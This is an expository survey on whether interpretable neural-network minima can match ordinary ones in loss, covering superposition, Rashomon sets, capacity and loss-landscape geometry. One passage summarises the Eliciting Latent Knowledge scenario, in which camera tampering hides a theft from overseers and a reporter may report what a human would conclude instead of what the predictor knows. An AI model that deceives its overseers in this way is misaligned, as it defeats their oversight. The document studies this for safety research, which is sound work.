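# Can neural networks be made interpretable at no cost in loss by choosing among equally good minima?

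## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers choose the examples, the architecture and the training procedure, but not the weights, and the finished network comes with no explanation of how it produces its outputs. Interpretability researchers try to explain this by working out what the parts of a trained network compute.

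How hard a network is to interpret depends partly on which weights training found. Many settings of the weights fit the training examples about equally well, and in some of them the individual parts are much easier to describe than in others. So one might steer training towards an interpretable network among the equally good ones, instead of trying to decode whatever network training produces. Nobody knows whether this works in general. It requires that an interpretable network with equally good performance exists, and that some choice of starting weights and training procedure reaches it.

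### Loss, minima and basins

Training minimises a single number, the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a network that outputs quantities, a common choice is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between each output and the right answer, averaged over the examples. For a language model, the loss is higher when the model gave less probability to the word that came next. The usual training method, gradient descent, computes the direction in which changing the weights lowers the loss fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats.

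A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each horizontal position is a setting of the weights. Training moves downhill, and a minimum's basin is the region from which training leads to that minimum. A basin can also have a flat bottom, which is a connected set of minima with the same loss. Equal-loss minima are different minima whose losses are the same or differ by less than a stated tolerance τ.

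Minima can differ in loss. In networks built only from linear layers, however, every minimum has the same loss if the loss function is convex and the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) relies on this result. Nonlinear networks have no such guarantee in general. Two networks with equal loss can also behave differently, since they can make different mistakes that average out to the same number, or agree on every training example and differ on other inputs.

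### Features, neurons and superposition

The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and they consist of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (its bias), and passes the result through an activation function. The most common activation function in this literature is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative numbers with zero. The number of neurons in a layer is its width, written k.

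A feature is a property of the input that is useful for the task, such as "this text is in French". This definition is somewhat vague. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If any function of the input is a feature, then "cat plus car" is as much a feature as "cat". If a feature must be a concept that people understand, then a chemical regularity doesn't count if a protein-folding network finds it before any chemist does. They tentatively prefer to define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. The circularity matters here because this definition comes close to assuming that enough neurons will always separate the features.

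A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. If a neuron fires only for French text, an observer who sees it fire knows that French text is present. If it also fires for dogs, the observer has to look at other neurons to find out which of the two is present.

One explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The smallest case stores two features in one number, h = f₁ − f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the features' strengths. ReLU(h) reads out the first feature and ReLU(−h) reads out the second. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, then h is 1 and the readouts correctly give 1 and 0. If both are present at strength 1, then h is 0 and both readouts wrongly give 0. This kind of error, where one feature disturbs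 the reading of another, is called interference. It matters less when features are rare. If each feature appears independently in one input out of a hundred, both appear together in one out of ten thousand. Superposition can therefore lower the loss, but it makes the layer harder to interpret.

Experiments on the subject often use artificial data, because the experimenter then knows what the features are. The usual symbols are N for the number of features, d for the number of input dimensions, k for the number of neurons and ε for how often a feature appears. If N is larger than k, there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. Even when there are enough, chance at initialisation can still lead to polysemantic neurons. Researchers call this incidental polysemanticity.

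### Three meanings of "no cost"

The strictest meaning of "no cost in loss" keeps the architecture, number of neurons and training budget fixed, and requires the interpretable minimum to have the same loss as the one ordinary training finds. No two training runs reach exactly the same loss, so "the same" means within the variation between runs that differ only in their random start. A developer competing on performance could adopt such a network at no disadvantage. If such minima exist, it is something of an accident that current networks are hard to interpret.

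A weaker claim is that the loss stays the same but the network needs more neurons or more computation. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) distinguishes the two claims and uses a small network in which the added parameters are easy to count. The network has 64 inputs and 512 outputs, so each hidden neuron adds 64 incoming weights, one bias and 512 outgoing weights, or 577 parameters. Going from 512 hidden neurons to 1,024 raises the total from 295,424 to 590,848. A scientist who wants to understand how a task can be done at all may gladly accept the larger network. But a company that trains the largest model it can afford could have spent the same money on lowering the loss, so a network that needs twice the size to reach the same loss may well have a higher loss on the same budget.

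The third claim allows the loss to rise above the best achievable, up to a tolerance τ. If L* is the best loss in a class of models, the Rashomon set of that class contains every model with loss at most L* + τ, and the question is whether the set contains an interpretable model. Plotting the best interpretability score reachable at each level of loss gives the capability-interpretability frontier. A tolerance suits anyone who must justify a network's decisions and can accept slightly worse ones, provided τ is stated and its meaning for the task is clear. A small rise in mean loss can hide large errors on rare inputs. Suppose a feature appears in one input out of 10,000 and ignoring it produces a squared error of 1 each time. Dropping the feature raises the mean loss by 0.0001, so a tolerance of 0.001 admits a network that has dropped ten such features.

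Rare features may be the ones an overseer cares about most. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center imagine a security system that guards a diamond in a vault. It is built around a predictor, a model that forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions would steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks fine. The predictor must in some sense have represented the tampering to forecast the picture. The problem is to extract that information, and they propose training a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about it.

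One proposal for making the predictor itself easier to read was to change its regularisation, meaning the additions to training that favour some weights over others, such as a penalty on large weights. Researchers at the Center were open in principle to changing how the predictor is trained, but they worried that this change could, in the worst case, badly damage its performance, because polysemantic neurons might simply work better. In their approach, one person proposes a training strategy and another looks for a plausible case in which it fails. A single such case is enough to reject the strategy, so a run of experiments in which making the predictor more interpretable happened not to hurt performance would settle little. They would need an argument that performance survives the change.

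Performance matters partly because of what other developers might do. Christiano and colleagues point out that if opaque systems turn out to be very effective, someone may have a strong incentive to build them, whatever more careful developers do. An interpretable predictor that performed clearly worse would then go unused where it mattered.

Their report also describes a choice between equal-loss solutions that matters for more than tidiness. One possible reporter translates what the predictor has inferred about the vault, while another works out what a human would conclude from watching the video. If the human labels are correct, both give the same answers on the training examples and so have the same loss. It is not obvious which one gradient descent would find.

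### An equal-loss choice worked through

In the simplest case where legibility adds no loss, a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The input x₁ is 1 if a text is in French and 0 otherwise, and x₂ likewise records whether the text mentions a dog. There is no activation function, so the output is y = V(Wx), where the matrix W maps the input to the hidden layer and V maps the hidden layer to the output. Let W be the identity matrix and V = (3, 1), and suppose that the resulting outputs are exactly right. The first hidden neuron then represents only whether the text is in French, and the second only whether it mentions a dog.

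We now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees, using the matrix R with rows (0.707, −0.707) and (0.707, 0.707). We replace W with RW, and V with VR⁻¹, which equals (1.414, 2.828). Since (VR⁻¹)(RW) = VW, every output stays the same.

| Text | Neurons before rotation | Neurons after rotation | Output of either network | Output after rotation if a ReLU is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, no dog | (1, 0) | (0.707, 0.707) | 3 | 3 |
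| Dog, not French | (0, 1) | (−0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 2 |
| French, with a dog | (1, 1) | (0, 1.414) | 4 | 4 |

Both neurons are now mixtures. The rotation changes neither the loss nor the usual penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which is 12 before and after.

Rotations are only part of this freedom. Braun and colleagues explain that in two-layer linear networks any invertible matrix Q can replace R, so the hidden layer can look like almost anything. For a task that sorts items into a hierarchy, they picked a solution whose hidden representations of the items trace the outline of an elephant. Among the solutions with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, the hidden layers can still differ, but only by rotations and reflections. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer with this freedom has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes one set of axes special,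 and they typically reserve the word "neuron" for layers that have one.

The example also shows that polysemanticity differs from superposition. After the rotation there are still two features in two dimensions, and their directions are perpendicular, so nothing is in superposition even though each neuron mixes both features. For this reason, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the directions of the features rather than by the neurons. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists perpendicular features that are not aligned with the neuron axes among the ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. In a linear layer, one can undo this kind of mixing without raising the loss.

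An activation function removes this freedom. The last column of the table shows the results when each hidden value passes through a ReLU. The original network is unaffected, because its hidden values are never negative on these inputs. In the rotated network, the ReLU changes the −0.707 for the text with a dog to 0, which raises the output from 1 to 2 and the squared error on that text from 0 to 1. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the output depends on which quantities each neuron represents.

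Two changes remain harmless. The first is to reorder the neurons, keeping each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with it. The second is to rescale a neuron by multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α (*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, 2026). Rescaling works because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) whenever α is positive, and it fails for activation functions without that property, such as the sigmoid and tanh. In the example, one could double the incoming weights of the "French" neuron and halve its outgoing weight from 3 to 1.5. A layer of k neurons has k such scaling factors and k! orderings (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026), so ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Neither change affects legibility,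 because the "French" neuron still fires for French, even if it moves or fires twice as strongly.

Some weight settings have symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling, although Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) prove in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that a substantial set of settings (one of positive measure) has none if no layer is narrower than the input. If no input can switch a neuron on, its weights can shift a little without effect, and so can the weight between two neurons in consecutive layers that are never active together. Neither change alters the working neurons. A later layer can also discard distinctions that earlier layers made, and then the earlier weights may have some freedom to change what working neurons compute without changing the network's output.

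Apart from such slack, a legible ReLU network and an illegible one are different solutions that no relabelling can turn into each other. Algebra guarantees that the two linear networks in the example have equal loss, but for two ReLU networks that work differently inside, equal loss has to be shown.

### Measures of interpretability

The evidence mainly uses three scores to compare such solutions. Circuit size is the number of neurons or weights in the smallest part of a network that can perform a given task. The assumption is that smaller circuits are easier to follow. This score is the natural one for weight-sparse networks, which researchers train so that most weights are exactly zero. The description score measures how well a short written description of what activates a neuron, such as "text about dogs", predicts whether the neuron fires on other inputs. The single-feature score measures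 how far each neuron responds to one feature alone, which requires knowing the features in advance.

Jermyn and colleagues compute the single-feature score by presenting one feature at a time and dividing a neuron's strongest response by the sum of its positive responses. They call a neuron monosemantic if it scores above 0.999, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. Before the rotation, both neurons in the example score 1. Afterwards, the neuron that responds with 0.707 to both French and dogs scores 0.5. The other responds with 0.707 to French and −0.707 to dogs, but it still scores 1 because the sum leaves out negative responses. A neuron can therefore get the top score while responding to two features, though this does no harm after a ReLU, which removes negative responses.

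## Theory: why an equally good interpretable solution may exist

The main argument for the existence of interpretable solutions is that if very many different models fit the same data about equally well, some of them are probably easy to understand. The statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Breiman believed that accurate models generally had to be complicated. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the Rashomon effect is evidence against this belief, because a large collection of good models will usually include simple ones. Whether it does depends on how the simple models are distributed among the good ones.

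### The existence theorem

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn this intuition into a theorem. Let F be the class of functions a learning method can choose from. Its Rashomon set again contains every function whose training loss is within τ of the best. F contains a smaller class S of simple functions. For instance, F could be all linear models and S only the scoring systems, which are linear models with a few whole-number coefficients that a doctor can add up by hand. The theorem gives a minimum number of simple functions in the Rashomon set without finding any of them. This would be useful because finding them can be NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

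The argument needs two main assumptions. The first is that every function in the Rashomon set has a simple function within distance δ of it, where the distance measures how far the outputs of two functions differ. If the simple functions were all concentrated in one part of F, the Rashomon set might contain none of them. The second is that the loss is K-Lipschitz, so that moving a distance r in function space changes the loss on any example by at most Kr. Without this limit, a simple function very close to a good one might still perform badly. Semenova and colleagues also assume that the loss is bounded, which they use to show that the simple functions perform about as well on new data as on the training data.

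The Rashomon set's 2δ-packing number, B, is the largest number of functions that can be chosen from it so that any two are more than 2δ apart. Each of these B functions has a simple function within δ. No simple function can be within δ of two of them, because those two would then be at most 2δ apart. So there are at least B different simple functions, and a larger Rashomon set generally has a larger B.

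These simple functions lie close to the Rashomon set, but the published proof does not show that they lie inside it, and some can lie outside. Suppose half of all borrowers default, and a model predicts the same default probability c for everyone. Its mean squared error is 0.25 + (c − 0.5)², so with τ = 0.03 the Rashomon set runs from about c = 0.327 to c = 0.673. Let the simple models be the multiples of 0.1, so that δ is 0.05. The predictions 0.33, 0.44, 0.56 and 0.67 are more than 0.1 apart, and no fifth one fits, so B is 4. The nearest simple models are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, but 0.3 and 0.7 have a loss of 0.29, above the limit of 0.28. The Rashomon set therefore contains only three simple models (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6), fewer than B.

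One way to repair the count is to raise the tolerance to τ + Kδ, since each simple function has at most Kδ more loss than its neighbour in the set. Another is to count only functions whose neighbours within δ are all in the set too, which gives the correct answer of three in the example. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the packing in the second way. A single simple model belongs to the Rashomon set if it lies within τ/K of the best complex model.

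This argument depends mainly on the covering assumption. In an artificial example from Semenova and colleagues, F contains 100,000 functions and S is a random sample of them. If 1% of the functions in F are good, a sample of 526 includes at least one good function with a probability above 99%. But interpretable models are not chosen at random. If the properties that make a model interpretable also tend to make it inaccurate, a set of 526 interpretable models could include none of the 1,000 good ones.

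### Noisy data

The theorem does not explain why Rashomon sets should be large. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes their size to noise in the labels, meaning that the right answer is partly random even when the inputs are known. For example, whether someone will be arrested within two years depends on events that no record contains.

The argument begins with the variance of the loss. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of cases, and someone flips each label with probability 0.2. The classifier now appears wrong on 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23% of cases. The loss on a single case is 1 if the classifier appears wrong and 0 otherwise, so its variance rises from 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.177.

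A higher variance makes performance on the training set a worse guide to performance on new data. Semenova, Chen and colleagues derive a bound whose main term is proportional to √(σ²/n), where σ² is the largest variance among the good models and n is the number of examples. If σ² rose as in the example, this term would nearly double, and it would take about 3.7 times as many examples to bring it back down. The analyst notices the problem in cross-validation (testing on data held out from training) and switches to a simpler class of models. On four real datasets, the decision trees selected by cross-validation became shallower as the researchers added noise. Finally, a larger fraction of the models in the simpler class is good. The researchers call this fraction the Rashomon ratio. They show the increase on 19 datasets and prove it for decision trees under some assumptions.

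However, a larger ratio need not mean more good models. If 1,000 of a million deep trees are good and 100 of a thousand shallow trees are good, switching to shallow trees raises the ratio from 0.1% to 10% but reduces the number of good models. Much of the increase therefore comes from the analyst's decision to discard complicated models. Semenova, Chen and colleagues also found that when the class is held fixed, the predictions of the good models tend to differ more from each other as noise increases, which suggests that the set of good models becomes more varied.

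The argument also concerns performance on new data. An analyst who moves to a simpler class of models may accept a higher training loss to get a lower loss on held-out cases. This tradeoff is worthwhile when overfitting is the problem, but it does not show that the simpler model is a minimum of the original training loss.

The practical claim is fairly well supported for tabular data about people. Rudin and colleagues use a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO. It has 23 variables on each borrower's credit history and records who defaulted. FICO released it for a competition in explaining black-box models, and the organisers did not expect an accurate interpretable model to exist.

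| Model | Accuracy on held-out data |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 69.7% ± 1.7 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% ± 2.2 |
| Boosted trees (many trees added together) | 72.3% ± 2.4 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% ± 2.3 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% ± 2.0 |
| Additive model with 11 variables | 72.4% ± 1.2 |
| One decision tree with seven leaves | about 72% |

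The last three models are interpretable, and the single tree took 8.1 seconds to find. The models also reach similar accuracy in different ways. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled the variable measuring how heavily a borrower uses revolving credit, the logistic regression's loss rose by 23%, but the two-layer additive model's did not change. With a spread of about two percentage points, though, the comparison could easily miss a real difference of one point. It therefore supports the claim that interpretable models perform equally well only within a tolerance τ of roughly that size.

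Other tabular results are less favourable. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which random forests were more accurate than the main transparent method, by less than 5% on average. A hospital might accept that gap for a model its doctors can check, but it would be large for a company that competes on accuracy.

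### From tables to deep networks

The theorem allows F to include neural networks, but it is hard to name a class of interpretable networks that contains a close approximation to every good one. A sparse decision tree can often replace a deeper one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr list further examples from approximation theory, including piecewise constant functions, polynomials and networks with one hidden layer. None of these is a class of interpretable transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

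General approximation results can also require very many pieces when there are many inputs. One such result uses M constant pieces to approximate functions of d inputs that do not vary too sharply. Its error bound is proportional to M^(−1/d), so halving the bound takes 2^d times as many pieces, or 1,024 times as many for ten inputs. Real tasks may be easier than this worst case. But an approximation with that many pieces would hardly count as simple, and even if it did, it would support only the claim that a much larger model can be interpretable without a higher loss.

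The theorem also counts functions, while the question here is about weights. The two linear networks from earlier compute the same function, so they count once, even though only one of them has neurons that each represent a single feature. A network can compute a simple function in an illegible way and might compute a complicated one legibly, so a theorem about simple functions does not establish whether a network is interpretable.

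Noise in the labels can make the Rashomon set large. Rudin and colleagues point out that the set can be extremely small if a complicated function determines the labels exactly. They add that the same problem arises when someone tries to imitate a finished model with a simpler one, because the finished model's outputs contain no noise. The set can also be large because the classes are far apart, as in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which almost any method works well.

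Rudin counts computer vision and language among the problems without noise, where she says very complex networks dominate. That classification is questionable for language. She defines a noisy problem as one in which the answer is random given the input, and predicting the next word of a text fits that definition, since the same opening can continue in many ways. But a language model's developer may lack the analyst's reason to simplify. If the developer has so much text that the network barely overfits, moving to a smaller class of models does little to improve results on new data.

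To answer doubts about deep learning, Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes image classifiers with an added layer of prototypes, which are parts of training images that the network picks out as typical of a class. To identify a bird, the network compares parts of the new picture with prototypes such as the head and throat of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and computes its answer by adding up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are approximately as accurate as the black-box networks they were derived from. This is evidence that a deep network can gain some interpretability with little loss of accuracy. But the prototype layer is at the end of the network, so although a user can see which prototype a patch resembles, the layers that compute the resemblance may be as hard to interpret as before.

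### When the restriction costs accuracy

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, study the statistical effects of requiring models to be interpretable, without defining interpretability. They let H be the set of all candidate models and H_I the subset that someone has judged interpretable. The judgement may depend on the task and the audience, but not on the training data. The members of H can be settings of the weights, so if two networks compute the same function, one may be judged interpretable and the other not. For the question about neural networks, a set of weight settings is more suitable than a set of functions.

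Because H_I is part of H, its best model cannot be better than the best model in H. Dziugaite and colleagues split a trained model's error into approximation error, which is the error of the best model in the class, and estimation error, which is the error added by having to choose a model from limited data. Restricting the learner to H_I cannot lower the approximation error, but it may lower the estimation error. Suppose the best model in H is wrong on 10% of new cases and the learner typically ends up 5 points worse, at 15%. If the best interpretable model is wrong on 12% but the learner ends up only 2 points worse, at 14%, the learned interpretable model has the lower error. With enough data to remove both estimation errors, its error would be 2 points higher.

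This explains how some researchers can find a trade-off and others a gain. It also shows why success on small, noisy tabular datasets is weak evidence about networks trained on vast datasets. The more data there is, the less the restriction can help by reducing overfitting. The approximation error remains, and the restriction avoids increasing it only if H_I contains a model as good as the best in H. For a given tolerance, *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) gives the equivalent condition that a trade-off arises when no model in the set of accurate ones is interpretable.

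Restricting training to interpretable solutions can make it harder even when the restriction doesn't raise the lowest achievable loss. Dziugaite and colleagues give a case in which learning a short logical formula that fits the data is computationally intractable, but learning a longer, less readable one is tractable. An interpretable solution with equal loss may therefore exist but be too hard to find with an ordinary amount of compute.

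### Where optimal and interpretable weights might meet

A geometric version of the existence argument treats each network as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Some points are optimal, and some are interpretable by a chosen definition. If the two sets share a point, that network is both. If we learn enough about the shape of each set, we may be able to prove that they intersect, or construct a point where they do.

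One candidate for the interpretable set is all networks in which a given neuron has no effect because its outgoing weights are zero. One could look for an optimal network of this kind, delete the neuron, and repeat until no optimal network has such a neuron. The result would be small but not necessarily easy to interpret, since a network with fewer neurons than features may have to represent features in superposition.

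Counting dimensions gives a rough idea of when the set of optimal weights should intersect the set of interpretable ones. In a space of P dimensions, two surfaces of dimensions a and b in general position intersect, if at all, in a set of dimension a + b − P. For example, two planes in ordinary space usually intersect in a line, since 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Suppose a network has 1,000,000 weights and optimality imposes 50,000 independent equations on them, so the optimal set has 950,000 dimensions. If interpretability means that a chosen 900,000 weights are zero, the interpretable set has 100,000 dimensions, and the two sets should intersect in 50,000 dimensions. If it means that a chosen 990,000 are zero, the count is −40,000, and surfaces in general position would not intersect.

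A positive count does not guarantee that two sets meet, though. Two parallel planes never meet, even though they have the same dimensions as two planes that cross. The optimal weights of a network have so much structure that this kind of failure is easy to produce. Suppose a task needs at least four hidden neurons and the network has ten, each with two incoming weights, one outgoing weight and no bias. Four neurons can perform the task while the other six have outgoing weights of zero. The twelve incoming weights of those six are then free, so the optimal set has at least twelve dimensions. Requiring seven particular neurons to have outgoing weights of zero adds seven equations, so the count predicts an intersection of at least 12 − 7 = 5 dimensions. But the three remaining neurons cannot perform the task, so no optimal network meets the requirement.

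The count also requires the optimal weights to form a manifold, a smooth surface with a definite dimension. Every level set of a submersion is a manifold, but this fact doesn't apply to the optimal weights because the loss is not a submersion there. A function that outputs a single number is a submersion only where its gradient is nonzero, and the gradient of the loss is zero at every minimum.

It can succeed if one looks at the network's outputs instead of its loss. Suppose a network with two weights computes w₁w₂x and is trained on one example with x = 1 and target t, so the loss is (w₁w₂ − t)². If t = 1, the optimal weights satisfy w₁w₂ = 1, which is a smooth curve with two branches. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights, (w₂, w₁), is nonzero everywhere on this curve. If t = 0, the optimal weights form two crossing lines, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0. Their union is not a manifold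 at the crossing point, where the gradient of the output is zero. An arbitrarily small change in t removes the crossing.

Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, gives the corresponding result for networks with more weights than training examples. A network with P weights that must produce b correct outputs on each of m examples has to satisfy bm equations. With a smooth activation function and squared loss, the weights with zero loss form a smooth manifold of dimension P − bm, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) restates the theorem and notes that the manifold may be empty. The proof that it is not empty covers networks whose last hidden layer has more neurons than there are training examples, though Cooper expects zero-loss solutions to appear at much smaller widths.

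These conditions exclude many practical networks. Networks that use ReLU fail the smoothness condition. A network with 270,000 weights and ten outputs, trained on 50,000 images, must satisfy 500,000 equations, which is more than its number of weights, so the theorem does not provide a manifold of solutions. A language model cannot reach zero loss if the same context in its training text has different continuations. Such networks may still have many equal-loss minima, but the argument from the outputs no longer gives the dimension of the set they form.

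### Paths between minima

Experiments offer more direct evidence about the shape of the low-loss region. In 2018 Garipov and colleagues showed that a simple curve through weight space can often connect two separately trained networks, with low loss all along it. Researchers call this mode connectivity. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) cites such work as a sign that the solutions have a manifold structure.

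A later small-scale replication connected two image classifiers, each with about 270,000 weights, by a Bézier curve, a smooth curve bent towards a control point. The gradient of the loss along the curve was close to zero, as it should be at minima. If the curve ran exactly through minima, the gradient would stay at zero along it, so the curvature of the loss in the curve's direction should also be zero. The measured curvature was smaller in that direction but not zero. The nonzero value may be noise, or the curve may run through nearly optimal networks and so lie in the Rashomon set for some small τ.

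If connected networks all work in the same way, a long path between them may offer no choice in interpretability. In an experiment in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021), networks with ten hidden neurons learned from data generated by a network with four. All 50 training runs reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶, and the trained networks contained groups of neurons with copied incoming weights. For a certain class of activation functions, the paper finds that all global minima lie in the connected set produced by expanding the smallest solution in this way. Moving through that set can change how a neuron's contribution is divided among its copies, but the network keeps the same working features. If the four original neurons are polysemantic, their copies in the wider networks are too.

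That result assumes unlimited data from a small network, which allows little variation among solutions. Real image classifiers seem to vary more. Garipov and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of networks along a curve gave better results than using one network. Averaging identical predictions would change nothing, so these networks must differ in some of their outputs. We can't tell from the gain how different their internal computations are, or whether any of the networks is easier to interpret.

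An interpretable minimum would be just as useful if no low-loss path connected it to the others, as long as training could reach it from some starting point. A path would matter to someone who already has an opaque network and wants to make it interpretable gradually without losing performance. But the usual method for finding a path starts from two trained networks, so someone has to find the interpretable network first. The method can then show that this network lies in the same low-loss region as an ordinary one.

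## Theory: why an interpretable solution may cost loss

The main argument against interpretable solutions at equal loss is that a network may have too few neurons to give each feature its own. If a task has N useful features and a layer has k < N neurons, assigning one feature to each neuron means dropping N − k features. Sharing neurons between features lets the layer keep more of them, but the features then interfere with each other. The interpretable layer has higher loss whenever dropping features raises the loss more than interference does.

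The earlier example of two features stored in one number, h = f₁ − f₂, shows how large the difference in loss can be. Suppose each feature has strength 1 when present and appears independently with probability ε. If h stores only the first feature and the network always outputs 0 for the second, the expected squared error is ε. If h stores both, Shi and colleagues put the error at 2ε², because the network misses both features when they appear together. When ε is 0.01, these errors are 0.01 and 0.0002. A network that stores only the first feature can lower its error to ε(1 − ε) by always outputting ε for the second. Storing both features in this way then gives a lower loss only when ε is below one third.

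### Capacity and marginal returns

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the choice as a problem of dividing up a limited resource. Let Wᵢ be the list of weights from feature i to the k neurons. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Cᵢ is 1 if Wᵢ is perpendicular to every other feature's weights, and it falls as the overlaps grow. A feature with no weights has capacity 0. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions along one dimension have capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each. Three features spread at 120 degrees in a plane have capacity 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 each, which adds up to 2. In general the capacities add up to at most k, so capacity can be read as the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies.

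The marginal return of a feature is the amount by which the loss falls when the feature gets a little more capacity. At the lowest loss, all features with a capacity strictly between 0 and 1 must have the same marginal return, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal return is still above this common level at a capacity of 1, and no capacity if its marginal return is below this level even at a capacity of 0.

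Whether features share a dimension depends on how the marginal return to capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. Suppose two equally important features compete for one dimension, and giving a feature capacity C lowers the loss by √C. Splitting the dimension equally lowers the total loss by 2 × √0.5 ≈ 1.41, while giving it all to one feature lowers it by 1. If the reduction is C² instead, an equal split lowers the total loss by 0.5, while giving the dimension to one feature still lowers it by 1. Falling marginal returns therefore favour sharing, and rising ones favour dedicated dimensions. The argument assumes that more capacity never raises the loss and that the weights can be set to achieve any permitted division of capacity.

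Scherlis and colleagues calculate the returns for a task in which the right answer is y = Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each neuron squares its input, and the network adds up the results and a bias. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their kurtosis κ, which is here the average of xᵢ⁴, is high for features that are usually near zero and occasionally large. The expected loss is

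(κ − 1) Σᵢ (|Wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first term is the error from giving features the wrong strength, which includes dropping them. The second is the error from interference. A higher kurtosis gives the first term more weight, so dropping features increases the loss more.

With two features of importance 1 and a single neuron, representing only one feature gives a loss of κ − 1, where κ is the kurtosis of each feature. If both share the neuron equally, the best weights give a loss of 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). A feature that is nonzero with probability ε, and then has a fixed size and a random sign, has a kurtosis of 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, the loss is 99 with a dedicated neuron and 3.9 with a shared one. For ε = 0.5, it is 1 with a dedicated neuron and 1.33 with a shared one. The two losses are equal at a kurtosis of 3, the value for normally distributed features, so at that value the monosemantic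 solution has no extra loss even though neurons are scarce. Scherlis and colleagues derive the same threshold for any number of features.

Above the threshold, the best network usually treats features differently according to their importance. Features with importance above a cutoff λ, which depends on how scarce dimensions are, each get their own dimension. Features with importance below 2λ/(κ − 1) get none, and those in between share dimensions. With a kurtosis κ of 100, features with importance between about 0.02λ and λ share. The most important features can therefore be easy to read even in a network that minimises the loss, but an overseer who cares about rarer or less important features may find them mixed together or missing.

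None of this applies if there are at least as many neurons as features, because every feature can then have capacity 1 and the loss in the quadratic model is zero. As in the earlier linear network, a rotation could still spread a feature over several neurons, but undoing it wouldn't change the loss, because the quadratic model's output doesn't change under rotation. Real training can still produce polysemantic neurons when there are enough neurons for every feature, but for reasons other than a shortage of capacity.

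One might try to remove the sharing by changing the loss so that marginal returns rise. This would require a definition of capacity that works for general architectures and some knowledge of what the features are. The resulting network would also minimise a different loss, so its loss on the original objective could be higher.

### Four features and one neuron

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023) gives a smaller example that uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for training language models. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next word. In the example, each text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each feature determines a different next word. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off.

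If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the right word whenever A is present. Otherwise it has to give each of the other three words a probability of 1/3, at a loss of ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model can always narrow the answer to two words, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron has the lower loss, although there is no superposition in the sense of overlapping directions.

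A neuron with two states can only divide the texts into two groups, and cross-entropy is lowest when the groups are equally common. The monosemantic neuron's disadvantage therefore depends on how often each feature appears. If A appeared in half of all texts and the other features in a sixth each, a neuron that fired only for A would be optimal.

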